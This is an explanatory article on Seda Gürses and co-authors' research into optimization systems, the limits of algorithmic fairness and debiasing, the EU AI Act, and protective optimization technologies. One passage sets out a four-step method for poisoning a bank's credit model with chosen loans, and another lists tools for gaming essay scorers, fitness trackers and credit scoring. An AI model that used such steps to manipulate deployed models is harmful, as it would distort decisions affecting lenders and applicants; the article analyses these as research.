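# Seda Gürses on optimization systems and protective optimization technologies

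## From packaged software to systems that optimize, 2016–2018

Seda Gürses is a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology who studies how companies build digital services and how those services affect the people and places around them. With several co-authors, she proposed protective optimization technologies (POTs), tools that affected people can use to change what a service senses, to reduce, shift or expose its harms. The proposal is based on an account of how software production has changed since the 1990s. Companies that once sold finished programs now run services, watch people use them and keep adjusting them towards a goal the company chooses, and some of the resulting harm can fall on people who never signed up.

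Gürses came to this subject from privacy engineering, which develops methods and tools for addressing privacy problems while a system is being built. She was a postdoctoral fellow at COSIC, a research group in KU Leuven's electrical engineering department, and a research associate at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. She was also a fellow at New York University in both media studies and information law. In November 2024, TU Delft's staff page, *Dr. F.S. (Seda) Gürses*, listed her as an associate professor in the Department of Multi-Actor Systems, in the Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management.

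Gürses (2016) presented an early form of the argument in a September 2016 talk, *Privacy Research Paradigms, Privacy Engineering and the Agile Turn*. She sorted computer scientists' work on privacy by its aim. Some researchers try to keep other people from obtaining data, for instance with secure messaging. Others try to give people a say over who uses their data and for what. A third group studies how people negotiate privacy in daily life and designs interfaces to help them. She asked whether the way developers now produce software changes the problem each group is working on.

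### The agile turn

In *Privacy after the Agile Turn* (2018), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on consumer privacy, Gürses and the legal scholar Joris van Hoboken describe three shifts that have transformed most of the software industry: from boxed product to service, from the customer's own computer to the cloud, and from planned to agile development. Each shift gives the provider, the company or body that runs a service, something it lacked before.

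In the 1990s, a customer bought software on disks in a plastic-wrapped package, installed it and maintained it alone, with little further contact with the software company. In *Protective Optimization Technologies (POT)*, the written version of a 2018 talk, Gürses (2019) compares Microsoft Word in that period with Office 365 or Google Docs. With the later products, the code stays on the provider's side, so the provider can change it at any time and can record which features people use and where they click. Providers can also charge by use or offer a free trial. Both require measuring use, so some tracking would remain even if nobody sold advertising.

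Few providers write the whole service themselves. Gürses's example is a website for photo albums, whose developers write the upload page and the filters but plug in other companies' services for payment, login, maps and advertising. They also rent development tools. One such tool, FullStory, gave developers a video-like replay of each visit, including what people typed into forms. The developers probably wanted to know where visitors got stuck, but researchers at Princeton found that FullStory also captured login details and other private information from visitors who thought they were dealing with one website.

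In the cloud, providers run their software for all their users on large pools of shared machines. Developers of boxed software had to hope that a program would work on each customer's hardware. A cloud provider chooses the hardware, holds everyone's data in one place and can run several versions of a program side by side. Gürses traces one possible beginning of this shift to an instruction at Amazon in 2001 or 2002, which some people attribute to Jeff Bezos, that every team must make its data and functions available through service interfaces.

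The way engineers develop software also changed. Under the older "waterfall" model, they wrote down the requirements, designed the system, built it, and two or three years later checked whether it matched what the client had ordered. By Gürses's account, about two thirds of such projects failed outright or ran far over budget or schedule. Maintenance took 60 percent of software costs, and 60 percent of that went to adding functions to old programs. Agile development replaces the long plan with short cycles in which engineers build a small feature, release it, see what happens, and revise it. Gürses and van Hoboken cite a 2009 blog post by Timothy Fitz that describes the company IMVU releasing new code fifty times a day.

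Together, these shifts make it easy to experiment on users. Suppose the photo site's developers cannot decide between two upload buttons. They run an A/B test, showing one button to half the visitors and the other to the rest. The service records who uploads and who leaves, and the team keeps the more profitable button and moves on to the next feature. Testing, which used to mean checking that software met its specification, here means checking how people react. It continues for as long as the service runs, so production and use are no longer separate phases.

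This is awkward for privacy law. Gürses and van Hoboken point out that existing regulation assumes production has a clear beginning and end, and that responsibility is hard to assign when a service is assembled from many others. Collecting data has also become part of making software, whether or not anyone later sells the data.

Gürses describes the research behind this account as exploratory, drawing on interviews and conversations, industry white papers, and legal and policy literature. That is a reasonable basis for explaining a mechanism, but weak evidence of how many companies work this way, or how intensively. She gave the failure rate for waterfall projects without a source. She also conceded that her sketch of agile methods was quick and unfair, and that anyone in computing since the 1960s would recognize a pendulum swing from mainframes to personal computers and back.

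### Privacy research designed for older software

Two years later, she and two colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL quantified part of the argument. In *Privacy Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Kostova, Gürses and Troncoso, 2020), they reviewed the privacy literature to see what kind of software its authors had in mind.

The running example is a bill for road use or electricity. Researchers have worked out how a company can charge each customer correctly without learning when that customer drove or switched on the oven. The usual design assumes that one team builds and controls everything, but in practice the company would probably hand the calculation to one outside service and the client database to another. Even if both services protect their data, the requests they receive can reveal how many clients the company has. The team therefore hides the number by sending dummy requests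 at a rate suited to the services' current speed. If one service then moves to a cheaper cloud plan and slows down, the team must accept either slower billing or weaker protection, even though the service's interface has not changed. Encryption and dummy traffic also make debugging harder, because agile developers often rely on data from live use.

Kostova and colleagues reviewed twelve academic methods for building privacy into systems. Eight assumed a monolith, a single program under one party's control, and nine assumed waterfall development. An earlier method by Gürses makes both assumptions. Most of the five industry standards in the review acknowledged services, but the most detailed of them dealt more with contracts and liability than with engineering.

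The larger count covers 118 privacy papers from three leading security conferences between 2015 and 2019. Only 23 (19 percent) mentioned the environment where the technology might be deployed, and 13 (11 percent) considered that requirements or the environment might change. Another 44 (37 percent) addressed none of the engineering factors on the reviewers' list, which included steps as modest as publishing code. Of the 40 papers that offered a component for larger systems, where one would expect the most attention to the environment, 10 discussed it and 3 allowed for change.

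These counts cover what researchers wrote, so they don't measure how often privacy technologies failed in real products. Kostova and colleagues also grant that researchers have good reasons to abstract from industry habits, including that many want an alternative to the industry's reliance on data collection. Still, the gap between research and industry practice is wide. Kostova and colleagues suggest that if agile services make strong privacy this hard to build, companies may also have to change how they produce software.

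### From knowing the world to rearranging it

By 2018 Gürses had broadened her criticism beyond privacy. Older information systems stored, processed and organized data, and the main fear was that somebody would know too much. Her group defines an optimization system as a digital service that uses live feedback to keep adjusting itself to maximize an objective chosen by its provider, such as profit, clicks or minutes of viewing. Such a system can also act on the data it gathers. Waze, Google's navigation app, for example, locates traffic and also reroutes it.

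In *Stirring the POTs*, a short essay from 2018, Gürses, Overdorf and Balsa credit the scholar Martha Poon with the original framing of this "optimization problem". A workshop paper from the same year, *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, by Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, indicates what they drew from her. It cites Poon's 2016 review essay on corporate capitalism and big data for the ideas that such systems exercise operational control, focusing on outcomes with little attention to the process that produces them, and that mass data collection concentrates resources and power in a few hands.

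The other central term, "externality", comes from economics and here means a cost that a system imposes on users, non-users or surroundings and that its provider does not bear. When Waze sends drivers off the highway and through a suburb, the drivers may save a few minutes, while residents get the noise and the town repairs the road. Economists usually reserve the word for effects on people outside a transaction. Gürses and her co-authors also apply it to effects on a service's own users, which matters for their best worked example. The group later formally defined the term as a shortfall in social utility.

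### Uber, and what a fairness test can see

*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018; revised for publication in 2020), the main paper on protective optimization technologies, analyzes the ride-hailing company Uber part by part. Riders and drivers supply data whenever they use the app. Other companies supply more. Google provides maps, and cookies or tracking pixels may report what Uber's users do on other websites. Some municipalities hand over data because they hope Uber will reduce what they spend on public transport. Markets and regulators set the conditions under which Uber adjusts fares and pay.

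Uber uses all this to match riders with drivers and to set a price for each ride and a wage for each driver. Kulynych and colleagues also cite reports and studies that link Uber to more congestion, more pollution, misuse of bike lanes and weaker public support for transit. Much of this harm affects people who have never used the app.

Computer scientists usually respond to harmful algorithms with algorithmic fairness, research that defines and enforces formal conditions against discriminatory outputs. One such condition is equal false-negative rates, which means that the algorithm turns down the same share of people who deserve a favourable decision in each group. For two groups a and b, the condition is P(rejected | deserving, group a) = P(rejected | deserving, group b). For example, a ride service might automatically block 20 of 1,000 competent drivers from the majority (2 percent) and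 12 of 200 from a minority (6 percent). It would fail the test, although it blocks fewer minority drivers in total. The provider could pass by blocking only 4 of the competent minority drivers, but also by blocking 60 of the competent majority drivers, since the condition requires only equal rates.

Uber has a roughly similar problem. Kulynych and colleagues cite work by Alex Rosenblat and others which found that customers' reviews are biased against minority drivers. Low ratings can get a driver blocked, so minority drivers may lose their work even if Uber's software never considers their race. A false-negative test could in principle detect this unfairness, but only with a measure of competence other than the ratings. If the ratings define competence, no competent driver is ever blocked, so the false-negative rate is zero for both groups and Uber passes the test.

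A fairness test that compares groups cannot detect wages that are low for everyone. Suppose every driver, whatever their background, earns $9 an hour. The pay gap between groups is zero, and it would still be zero if Uber paid everyone $15 or $5. Overdorf and colleagues write that "distributing suppressed wages fairly is not quite the ultimate objective." The test misses this harm whether or not it counts as an externality, and an economist might fairly argue that it doesn't, because the driver accepted the wage. Some drivers have tried to remedy the problem themselves by switching off their apps together to push prices up.

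### The harms listed in 2018

Gürses and colleagues list eight externalities of optimization:

1. The objective itself is antisocial, as when a navigation app serves each driver's interest and makes congestion worse overall.
2. Pursuit of the objective has side effects on bystanders and places.
3. The system serves only some of its users well. Pokémon Go, a game played on a map of the real world, offers more to players in cities than in the countryside.
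4. The provider learns by trial and error, and users and their surroundings carry the risk.
5. A system built on data from one place performs badly in another (distributional shift).
6. The system finds a shortcut that satisfies the objective on paper without the intended effect.
7. Errors fall unevenly. A classifier that gets 900 majority cases right and 100 minority cases wrong still scores 90 percent.
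8. The search for better results rewards mass data collection.

Overdorf and colleagues, who condensed the first version of the POTs paper for their workshop, list seven harms. Their list omits the antisocial objective, which they discuss separately and at more length. Neither text measures how common or serious any of these harms is. Most of the evidence comes from press reports and single studies, which are enough to show that such harms happen, but not to support the claim in Gürses's talk that optimization systems always come with externalities.

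Several entries resemble problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper in which Dario Amodei and colleagues set out practical research problems in preventing accidents with machine learning. *Stirring the POTs* cites that paper once, to support the point that externalities arise from how people specify objective functions, the formulas a system maximizes. Amodei and colleagues also discuss side effects, risky exploration, distributional shift and shortcuts to the objective, but the essay cites someone else for each of these, usually a journalist.

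Overdorf and colleagues object to the word "accident", which Amodei and colleagues use for unintended harm from poor design. They reply that this framing leaves out providers who act deliberately, and that better design tools don't help when a provider has no wish to use them. Their most direct evidence of bad faith is an allegation, made in a class action, that Facebook inflated video viewing times by as much as 900 percent to raise advertising revenue. Uber's wages are a better example because the argument doesn't depend on proving deception. Pay is a cost to the company, so a system that maximizes its profit will tend to hold pay down when it is working exactly as designed.

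## Why a fair algorithm can leave a harmful system, 2018–2021

Research on algorithmic fairness usually leaves it to the provider to debias its model by changing the data, training or outputs until the model meets a chosen fairness condition. In their 2018 workshop paper, Overdorf and colleagues dispute four assumptions behind this approach: that providers want to fix the harms, that they can, that only systems that make decisions or recommendations matter, and that removing bias from those systems is enough.

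Uber's interest in low wages casts doubt on the first assumption, that providers are willing to fix the harm their systems cause. Pokémon Go casts doubt on the second, that they are able to, because its maker, Niantic, had difficulty correcting the shortage of game locations in some areas. Waze has no explicit way to hear from residents who don't use the app. Companies tend to collect data that is easy to capture, so even a willing provider may lack the data it needs.

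Most fairness research concerns systems that take in one person's data and return a decision about that person, such as a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A navigation app doesn't fit this pattern, because the people living along a route appear in neither its inputs nor its outputs. Many fairness methods also treat the world as fixed, although a policing algorithm can change its own data. Police record more crime where they patrol more, and the algorithm may then send more patrols to the same streets.

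Subprime loans can harm borrowers even when they are distributed without bias, much as low wages harm Uber's drivers even when they are equal. Overdorf and colleagues point out that parity is only one way to judge an allocation, which could also be judged by its total benefit, how the worst-off person fares, or whether it repairs a past injustice. They would prefer to use regulation, taxation, stricter design and democratic governance to make providers take responsibility for these harms, and propose tools for outsiders as a fallback.

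### The world and the machine

The 2020 paper on protective optimization technologies makes the argument more precise. Kulynych and colleagues borrow a model from Michael Jackson, a software engineer who wrote in the 1990s about how to work out what a program should do. Jackson separates the machine from its application domain, the people, places and institutions among which it operates. The two meet only in what the machine can sense or affect. He then distinguishes four things:

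- **K, the domain assumptions**, describe the world before the machine arrives.
- **R, the requirements**, describe what should be true of the world afterwards.
- **S, the specification**, describes what the machine must do, mostly in terms of its inputs and outputs.
- **P, the program**, carries out S.

A program can meet its specification (S) and still miss the requirements if the engineers were wrong about the environment it runs in (K) or left something out of the requirements they wrote down (R). Most fairness conditions constrain the specification.

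Predictive policing shows what can go wrong with K, the assumptions about the environment in which an algorithm operates. As an illustration, suppose an algorithm sends 100 patrols to each of two neighbourhoods of equal size, and its specification, S, defines that as fair. In one neighbourhood, 2 percent of patrols end in a wrongful stop. In the other, where most residents belong to a minority, 6 percent do. The minority neighbourhood therefore gets six wrongful stops and the other gets two. The algorithm has met S, but the engineers ignored how police already treat the two populations.

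Airbnb could make hosts accept guests of every background at the same rate, a condition that applies to data its software handles. That data doesn't cover rents or the make-up of the neighbourhood, where the harm occurs. If short lets push up rents, local tenants lose out however fairly hosts treat their guests.

The program can also cause harm while optimizing its own operation. Kulynych and colleagues cite research on Facebook's advertising, where predictions about who will respond to an ad can produce a discriminatory audience. A fairness fix may itself cause harm if it requires the provider to collect more personal data.

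Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that Jackson's model is limited because it assumes that people build machines to solve problems and improve the world. It can't account for a provider that gains from the harm, so they turn to economics for this case.

### The cost of misjudging social utility

Their formal model starts with a generous provider, one that wants to benefit society as well as itself. The provider chooses the system's settings, θ. Each choice has a value U(θ), the provider's gain, and a value B(θ), its true social utility, which measures how good the effects are for people and surroundings. The provider can't see B directly, so it works with its own version, B̂.

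The provider first discards any setting that it could improve on one measure without losing on the other. (Economists call the remaining settings Pareto-optimal.) Among these it picks the one with the highest B̂, which is θ*. A provider that knew the true B would follow the same procedure and arrive at θ°. The externality is the difference in true social utility:

ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°)

Kulynych and colleagues concentrate on negative values because they are studying harms, but ΔB can never be positive under these definitions. The idealized provider puts social utility first and uses profit only to break ties, so θ° is a setting with the highest possible B. The loss therefore comes only from misjudging B, not from greed.

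Suppose a navigation app sends a share θ of traffic through a town, and B = −(θ − 0.1)² measures how well the town does. B is highest, at zero, when the share is 0.1, perhaps because the town's shops want some visitors. A well-meaning provider who believes the best share is 0.4 is off by 0.3 and causes ΔB = −0.09. If the provider chooses 0.7 instead, the error doubles to 0.6 and the loss quadruples, to ΔB = −0.36.

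If a provider that only maximizes profit replaces the generous one, and profit peaks at 0.8, the loss is 0.49. Kulynych and colleagues expect indifference to do more damage than ignorance. It does here, but only because profit peaks so far from the town's optimum. If profit peaked at 0.2, the indifferent provider would cause a loss of 0.01, less than either well-meaning provider.

The paper's appendix derives a roughly quadratic relationship of this kind for a broader class of functions. It imagines correcting the provider's view slightly, by replacing B̂ with (1 − ε)B̂ + εB for a small ε, and asks how quickly true social utility improves. The approximate answer is

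−∇B(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇B(θ*)

where ∇B(θ*) is the slope of true social utility at the chosen setting, and H describes the curvature of the provider's combined objective. The slope appears twice, so doubling it quadruples the result. In the town example, with B̂ = −(θ − 0.4)² and no weight on profit, the slope is −0.6 and the curvature is −2, which gives 0.18. A one percent correction would thus recover about 0.0018. For the provider who believes in 0.7, the same correction recovers about 0.0072.

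The derivation assumes that U, B and B̂ are smooth and strictly concave, meaning each has at most one peak and curves downwards everywhere. It also assumes that B̂ is close to its peak at θ*, and it replaces the true functions with linear approximations that hold only for small changes. A road that suddenly jams once traffic passes some level would break these assumptions. If the result holds, it also gives a good reason to help willing providers understand the people they affect, because a provider that halves its error removes three quarters of the loss.

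### Harms that better knowledge would not cure

In the model, better information corrects two kinds of mistake. The provider may misunderstand what some of its users need, or it may leave non-users out of B̂, as a housing platform does if it counts only hosts and guests. If B̂ matches B, ΔB is zero.

Other harms remain even when the provider knows everything. A facial recognition system may work equally well on every skin colour and still deprive the whole population of its privacy. This harm comes from the system's purpose, and greater accuracy could make it worse. Sometimes no good option exists. If every available job is dangerous, an algorithm can share the jobs out evenly, but it can't give anyone a safe one.

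The formula handles these cases badly because it compares a system with the best version of the same system. If every setting of a surveillance network is harmful, the least harmful one still has ΔB = 0. Kulynych and colleagues nevertheless call the remaining damage an externality. To count it, they would need to compare the system with having no system at all, or include "switched off" among the possible settings.

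Waze probably lacks the resources to account for every resident's needs and every street's peculiarities, and it doesn't control the other navigation apps whose traffic mixes with its own. The model also assumes that companies have no bad incentives, but these are probably the most important obstacle to preventing harm when a company's profit depends on it.

### Doubts about utility functions

Kulynych and colleagues distrust the utility functions they use. They write that no function can capture all the nuance of human needs, and that utility functions leave out politics and differences in power. They also cite the economist Amartya Sen's criticism of utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by the total welfare they produce. Sen objects to valuing things only by their consequences or by people's own sense of satisfaction, to maximizing welfare regardless of who gets it, and to counting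 resources while ignoring what particular people can do with them.

The objection about distribution applies to the traffic example. If a new route saves each of 1,000 drivers one unit of trouble and causes each of 50 residents ten units, the total improves by 500. A provider that adds up utilities would approve the route, although the residents get nothing in return. B need not be a plain sum, so one could fix this by giving more weight to the worst-off. It is harder to see how any weighting would account for the residents' lack of a say in the decision.

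These doubts weaken the idea that anyone could measure B, and the model doesn't estimate it for any real service. They matter less for its main use, which is to separate ignorance from bad incentives and harmful purposes. Kulynych and colleagues admit that they struggled to justify their own remedy in these terms, because a tool that lowers the provider's utility looks like a loss when the goal is to maximize that utility.

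In reply to the broader criticism, fairness researchers make a strong case that a formal condition can be useful without settling what is just. It can expose discrimination and give courts and auditors something definite to test. In *Beyond Debiasing* (2021), Balayn and Gürses quote Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who offer their metric as statistical evidence and leave judges to decide which groups to compare and how large a disparity is illegal.

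Such tests don't always need the provider's help. The news organization ProPublica audited COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, by building its own dataset from several sources. Some companies widened their facial recognition datasets after public audits found racial and gender bias. Kulynych and colleagues credit fairness research with showing how algorithms discriminate, but they argue that the same tests can't detect rising rents or a harmful purpose.

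### The case against relying on debiasing

*Beyond Debiasing* presents this argument to European lawmakers. Agathe Balayn and Gürses, both at TU Delft, wrote it for European Digital Rights, a network of civil society organizations. They found that EU policy documents treated debiasing, especially of datasets, as a proven remedy for discrimination by AI.

They give an example of dataset debiasing. In a bank's records, 300 of 1,500 women received a loan (20 percent), compared with 900 of 3,000 men (30 percent), a ratio of 0.67. Counting 100 of the successful women twice raises the women's rate to 400 in 1,600, or 25 percent, and the ratio to 0.83. A model trained on the altered records will probably treat men and women more equally. But the change doesn't address why women received loans less often, and a woman who gets a loan she can't repay may end up poorer.

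Balayn and Gürses also stress that fairness conditions can conflict. Suppose 50 of every 100 defendants in group A would reoffend, and 20 of every 100 in group B. A tool catches 80 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 80 percent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. The tool treats the groups alike by both measures, but it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who would not reoffend (20 percent) and only 4 of the 80 in group B (5 percent). As long as the reoffending rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, it can't equalize all three measures. Someone, usually the provider, has to choose which ones to equalize.

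Other difficulties arise in practice:

- **Categories.** Developers may record gender as binary or use skin colour as a stand-in for race. Most metrics compare two groups at a time, which says little about the particular discrimination that, for example, Black women face.
- **Later changes.** Bias can return when engineers compress a model, retrain it for another task or use it on a different population. People may also act on its outputs in a biased way.
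- **Superficial fixes.** Google's image software more often mistook a thermometer for a gun when the hand holding it was dark-skinned. Google responded by requiring more confidence before the software used the label "gun".
- **Gaming.** A provider can choose the metric, threshold or test data after seeing which ones make its system look fair. Some hiring companies that claimed to be unbiased had left class and disability out of their analysis.

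Much of this evidence comes from fairness researchers themselves, who proved that metrics conflict and interviewed engineers about the practical problems. The report reviews that work and contains no new experiments. Its criticism therefore applies more to policymakers who exaggerated what debiasing could do than to the researchers who developed it.

Balayn and Gürses still accept debiasing for the narrow applications it suits. They see more value in independent bias audits. These can catch obvious problems before a wider investigation of the system and its purpose, but passing one wouldn't mean that the system is harmless.

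They therefore want policymakers to learn the limits of debiasing, reduce providers' discretion, and consider harms to people whom a system never assesses. In their view, affected people should be able to trigger audits and seek redress, and regulators should be able to ban harmful systems, including those that supposedly detect criminality from a face. They also want policymakers to protect public institutions that adopt AI and to consider the power of the companies that own the underlying infrastructure.

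Balayn and Gürses want hard limits on access to sensitive data, because debiasing could become an excuse for watching minorities more closely. This is hard to reconcile with their other recommendations, since an auditor can't compare error rates by ethnicity without some information about ethnicity. They recognize that European activists disagree about collecting such data, and they propose oversight and further research, but these don't resolve the conflict.

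### Bias in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, goes beyond cleaning datasets, but it still treats bias largely as a technical defect. In *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) argues that the Act is best understood as product safety law. It sets out how providers of high-risk systems should reduce bias, and leaves the question of illegal discrimination to existing EU non-discrimination law. Deman's paper is a student thesis, though it draws on legal commentaries and on a 2025 article by Keketso Kgomosotho, who makes a similar distinction.

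Several articles of the Act address bias in high-risk systems. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act never defines "bias". Article 14 requires human oversight and warns that people may rely too heavily on a system's output. Article 15 covers feedback loops, such as the one between patrols and recorded crime. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation from the organization that used the system.

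In Jackson's terms, most of these duties concern the specification. Article 9 does require providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which belong to the world outside the machine. But it covers only risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Deman reads the article as not requiring them to identify any other risks. That would exclude some of the harms that Kulynych and colleagues consider beyond a provider's power to fix.

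The Act does regulate some systems according to their purpose. For example, it bans social scoring even if the scores treat different groups equally. This is closer to what Balayn and Gürses asked for than any requirement about data quality.

Deman also finds no provision for bias that emerges when several AI systems interact, because the duties apply to each system separately. Whether the other provisions will work is uncertain. Courts have had no chance to clarify the high-risk requirements because the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, education and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

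## Protective optimization technologies, from the 2020 designs to their successors

A fairness condition leaves harm in place when the provider doesn't understand it, can't repair it or profits from it. Kulynych and colleagues designed protective optimization technologies (POTs) for these cases. With a POT, affected people act from outside a system to change what it senses, so they don't need the provider's agreement. Kulynych and colleagues argue that affected people are well placed to design such tools because they feel the harm directly and know their own needs better than a provider could.

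Ideally, a POT eliminates a harm. Failing that, it may reduce the harm or shift it to where it does less damage. The remaining aim is to expose how much a provider depends on controlling people and their surroundings, which the provider reveals if it changes its service to defeat the POT. This makes it hard to say when a POT has failed, since even a defeated one can achieve this last aim.

The definition covers more than software. Uber responds to street layouts and pay regulations as well as to what drivers do in the app, so a law that raises wages or a mayor's redesign of a street can also count as a POT.

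### Planning for the provider's response

An optimization system adjusts itself to whatever it senses, so people who change its inputs have to anticipate how it will respond. Kulynych and colleagues write this as a problem with two levels:

min over x′ of { C(x → x′), −B_pot(θ\*) }, where θ\* = argmax over θ of U(x′, θ)

Here x stands for the inputs the system would normally receive, x′ for the changed inputs, and C for the cost of changing them. At the inner level, the provider sees x′ and picks the settings θ\* that maximize its gain, U. At the outer level, the people deploying the POT look for changes that keep C low and lead the provider to settings with a high B_pot, which measures social utility as they see it and may differ from the provider's estimate.

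Low cost and high social utility usually conflict, so the formula has no single best answer. The paper's two case studies therefore fix one goal and optimize the other.

### Tools people already use

Kulynych and colleagues list 17 existing tools that fit the definition, although their makers often had other purposes. Only three of the tools need collective action. AdNauseam, by Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum, clicks on every ad a user receives, which floods the advertising network with false information. It needs many users because one person's clicks make no visible difference. Uber drivers have to act together when they switch off their apps to induce surge prices. Workers for the delivery service Instacart asked customers to tip 22 cents in the app and the rest in cash. Jobscan, by contrast, helps a single applicant edit a résumé to get past hiring software.

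Providers may complain that people who use such tools are gaming the system. Kulynych and colleagues reply that they are concerned with social justice, where POTs help the people least equipped to cope with optimization. That reply depends on who uses a tool, and a tool can't check who is using it. Their list of POTs includes a generator of essays that score well on the GRE, an American admissions test, and a way to fool a fitness tracker and collect insurance benefits. Other test-takers and policyholders could reasonably call this cheating. Kulynych and colleagues also published code that includes a design for evading a credit-scoring model, which they label "gaming" and left out of the paper.

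### Slowing the streets of Leonia

When the highway was busy, Waze sent drivers through Leonia, New Jersey, a town next to the George Washington Bridge into New York City. The first case study identifies the streets where Leonia should slow traffic, for example with speed bumps, stop signs or lower speed limits, so that the shortcut no longer saves time.

The method treats the town as a graph, in which road segments connect junctions and each segment has a travel time. Drivers leave the highway at point a and rejoin it at point b, and t\* is the time between these points by highway. Kulynych and colleagues don't know Waze's algorithm, so they assume that it diverts drivers whenever some route through town takes less than t\*. They then solve:

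minimize Σ c(s)·μ(s), subject to t(e) ≥ t\* for every route e from a to b

μ(s) is 1 if the town slows segment s and 0 if not. The cost c(s) is the segment's length, because changing a longer road probably affects more people. Computer scientists call this problem shortest-path network interdiction, and standard optimization software can solve it.

Suppose a town has two separate routes that drivers can take instead of the highway. The first has two 2-minute segments, and the second has a 2-minute and a 3-minute segment. The town can make any segment take up to 75 percent longer. If the highway takes 5 minutes, only the first route is a shortcut, and slowing one of its segments to 3.5 minutes raises its time to 5.5 minutes, longer than the highway's. If the highway takes 6 minutes, the town must slow three segments, both on the first route (7 minutes in total) and one on the second (at least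 6.5). Once the highway takes more than 7 minutes, the town cannot keep the traffic out by slowing streets.

Leonia's graph has 251 junctions and 661 segments. In the simulation, Waze starts diverting drivers when the average highway speed falls to about 31 mph. If the town can make each segment take 25 percent longer to drive, it can hold off the traffic until the highway slows to 26 mph. If it can make each segment take 75 percent longer, it can hold off the traffic until 19 mph, but that is drastic, since traffic on a 25 mph street would slow to about 14. In Lieusaint, France, which has 1,248 segments, the 75 percent increase holds off diversion until the highway slows to about 10 mph instead of 16. The solver also found a solution for Fremont, California, which has 19,313 segments.

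These figures come from map data and estimated travel times, not from a trial on real streets. Residents also have to use the slower streets, so Kulynych and colleagues measured how much longer an average trip within town would take. More protection made these trips longer, especially in Lieusaint. If highway traffic stops completely, the route through town becomes the better one, whatever the town does to its streets.

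Drivers who avoid Leonia may go through the next town instead, so this POT may only shift the harm. If that town runs the same software, the two towns enter an arms race. Kulynych and colleagues expect the groups with the most knowledge and resources to win such contests, which could leave the people who most need protection worse off. They call for POTs that help weaker groups respond, but neither of their designs does this.

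### What became of Leonia's road closure

In January 2018, Leonia banned non-residents from most of its roads during rush hours. The police chief, Tom Rowe, blamed apps for sending thousands of cars a day through a town with 18 officers, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018). In *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018), the planning scholar Kelcie Ralph suggested making the streets so slow that apps would not route drivers onto them, which is essentially the idea that Kulynych and colleagues later formalized.

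The ban relied partly on Waze. The company changed its app to show the closures, and Rowe praised its cooperation, the Butler Eagle reported. The ban also drew complaints about displaced traffic. Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who commuted through Leonia and sued the town, said the ban was pushing cars into neighbouring towns, according to BTPM (2018). Nearby Englewood sent a lawyer to a Leonia council meeting to object, Michael Olohan reported in *Street fight moves back to court room*.

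On 30 August 2018, Judge Peter Bariso declared the closures void because they affected a state road and Leonia had not obtained state approval, as he recounts in *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (2018). He also ordered the town to take down its signs and notify Waze, CBS News reported. Leonia passed revised rules that September, and the state's transportation commissioner rejected them without a full review. In *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers* (2020), an appeals court ordered the commissioner to review the rules properly. She rejected them again, and the court upheld her decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers* (2022).

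The commissioner found that Leonia had relied on a 1998 study, and that the state's traffic counts did not show that the town's rush-hour problems came from drivers cutting through from the highways to the bridge. If she was right, Leonia was a poor example, though the method could still help a town with a real shortcut problem. Slowing traffic might also have fared better in court, since the state said in the Rosa case that New Jersey towns can change speed limits without its approval unless the change affects a state highway.

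### Borrowing to change a credit model

In the second case study, a bank's model wrongly rejects loan applicants with little money in their accounts. A group of people takes out carefully chosen loans and repays them. When the bank retrains its model on the enlarged records, the model rejects fewer of these applicants. This is a form of poisoning, which means adding chosen examples to a model's training data to change its later decisions. Attackers usually do this to make a model worse, but this group wants to correct the model's errors.

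Kulynych and colleagues choose the loans in four steps:

1. They take repaid loans from outside the target group and generate variants by changing any details a borrower could change.
2. They discard variants that the bank's current model would reject.
3. They add each remaining variant to the bank's data by itself, retrain the model, and score it by its errors on the target group plus a penalty meant to limit changes to other people's results.
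4. They pick the variants with the best scores, up to a fixed number.

This is quick for a simple model, but because the method scores each loan separately, it can miss how several loans interact.

The simulation used 1,000 German loan records, 800 for training and 200 for testing. The bank's model was right 75.5 percent of the time, not much better than approving everyone, since borrowers had repaid 70 percent of the loans. Ten added loans, equal to 1.25 percent of the training data, reduced wrongful denials in the target group by 9. When other people also borrowed before the bank retrained, they fell by 7. Wrongful denials outside the group stayed about the same on average.

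The model also granted more loans to people in the target group who couldn't repay. These errors rose sharply from the seventh added loan, which began to change how the model weighed a loan's purpose. Kulynych and colleagues describe this as shifting harm to the bank, but borrowers who default are harmed too. A bank that tries to recover its losses could make things worse for other applicants.

They also raise a deeper objection, "predatory inclusion". Lenders charge more when they see more risk, so poorer people get more expensive loans. Even a POT that gets them better terms at first could leave them dispossessed in the long run. Kulynych and colleagues doubt that any technology can counteract this.

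The plan depends on optimistic assumptions. The group needs the bank's training data, or data similar enough for the poisoning to still work. It also needs members who resemble the rejected applicants but can still get a loan and repay it. If a bank had a million records and the same proportion were necessary, members would have to take out 12,500 loans. Kulynych and colleagues call the plan idealistic, but defend it as the only way to influence an unjust system that offers no other means of feedback.

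A bank that also tracked purchases, locations and phone use would be even harder to influence. Kulynych and colleagues concede that people facing continuous tracking across many channels would have to create "optimized doubles" of themselves. The traffic design largely avoids this problem because it changes the road itself, so every phone on a slower street actually moves more slowly.

Adrian Colyer, who reviewed the paper on his blog in February 2020, agreed that the harms were real but wasn't convinced that POTs were the answer. He thought it would be hard to organize enough people to disrupt a large provider, and hard to win an arms race against one.

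### How many people it takes

Later research has made the first of these doubts more precise. In *Data Leverage* (2020), Vincent, Li and colleagues study the power people have because technology companies depend on their data. They write that POTs informed their idea and call the two concepts "synergistic". People can withhold or delete data, poison it, or give it to a competitor. The threat of doing so can also get a company to change its practices before anyone touches the data. But models tend to gain less and less from additional data, so a few people withholding or deleting theirs may barely affect them.

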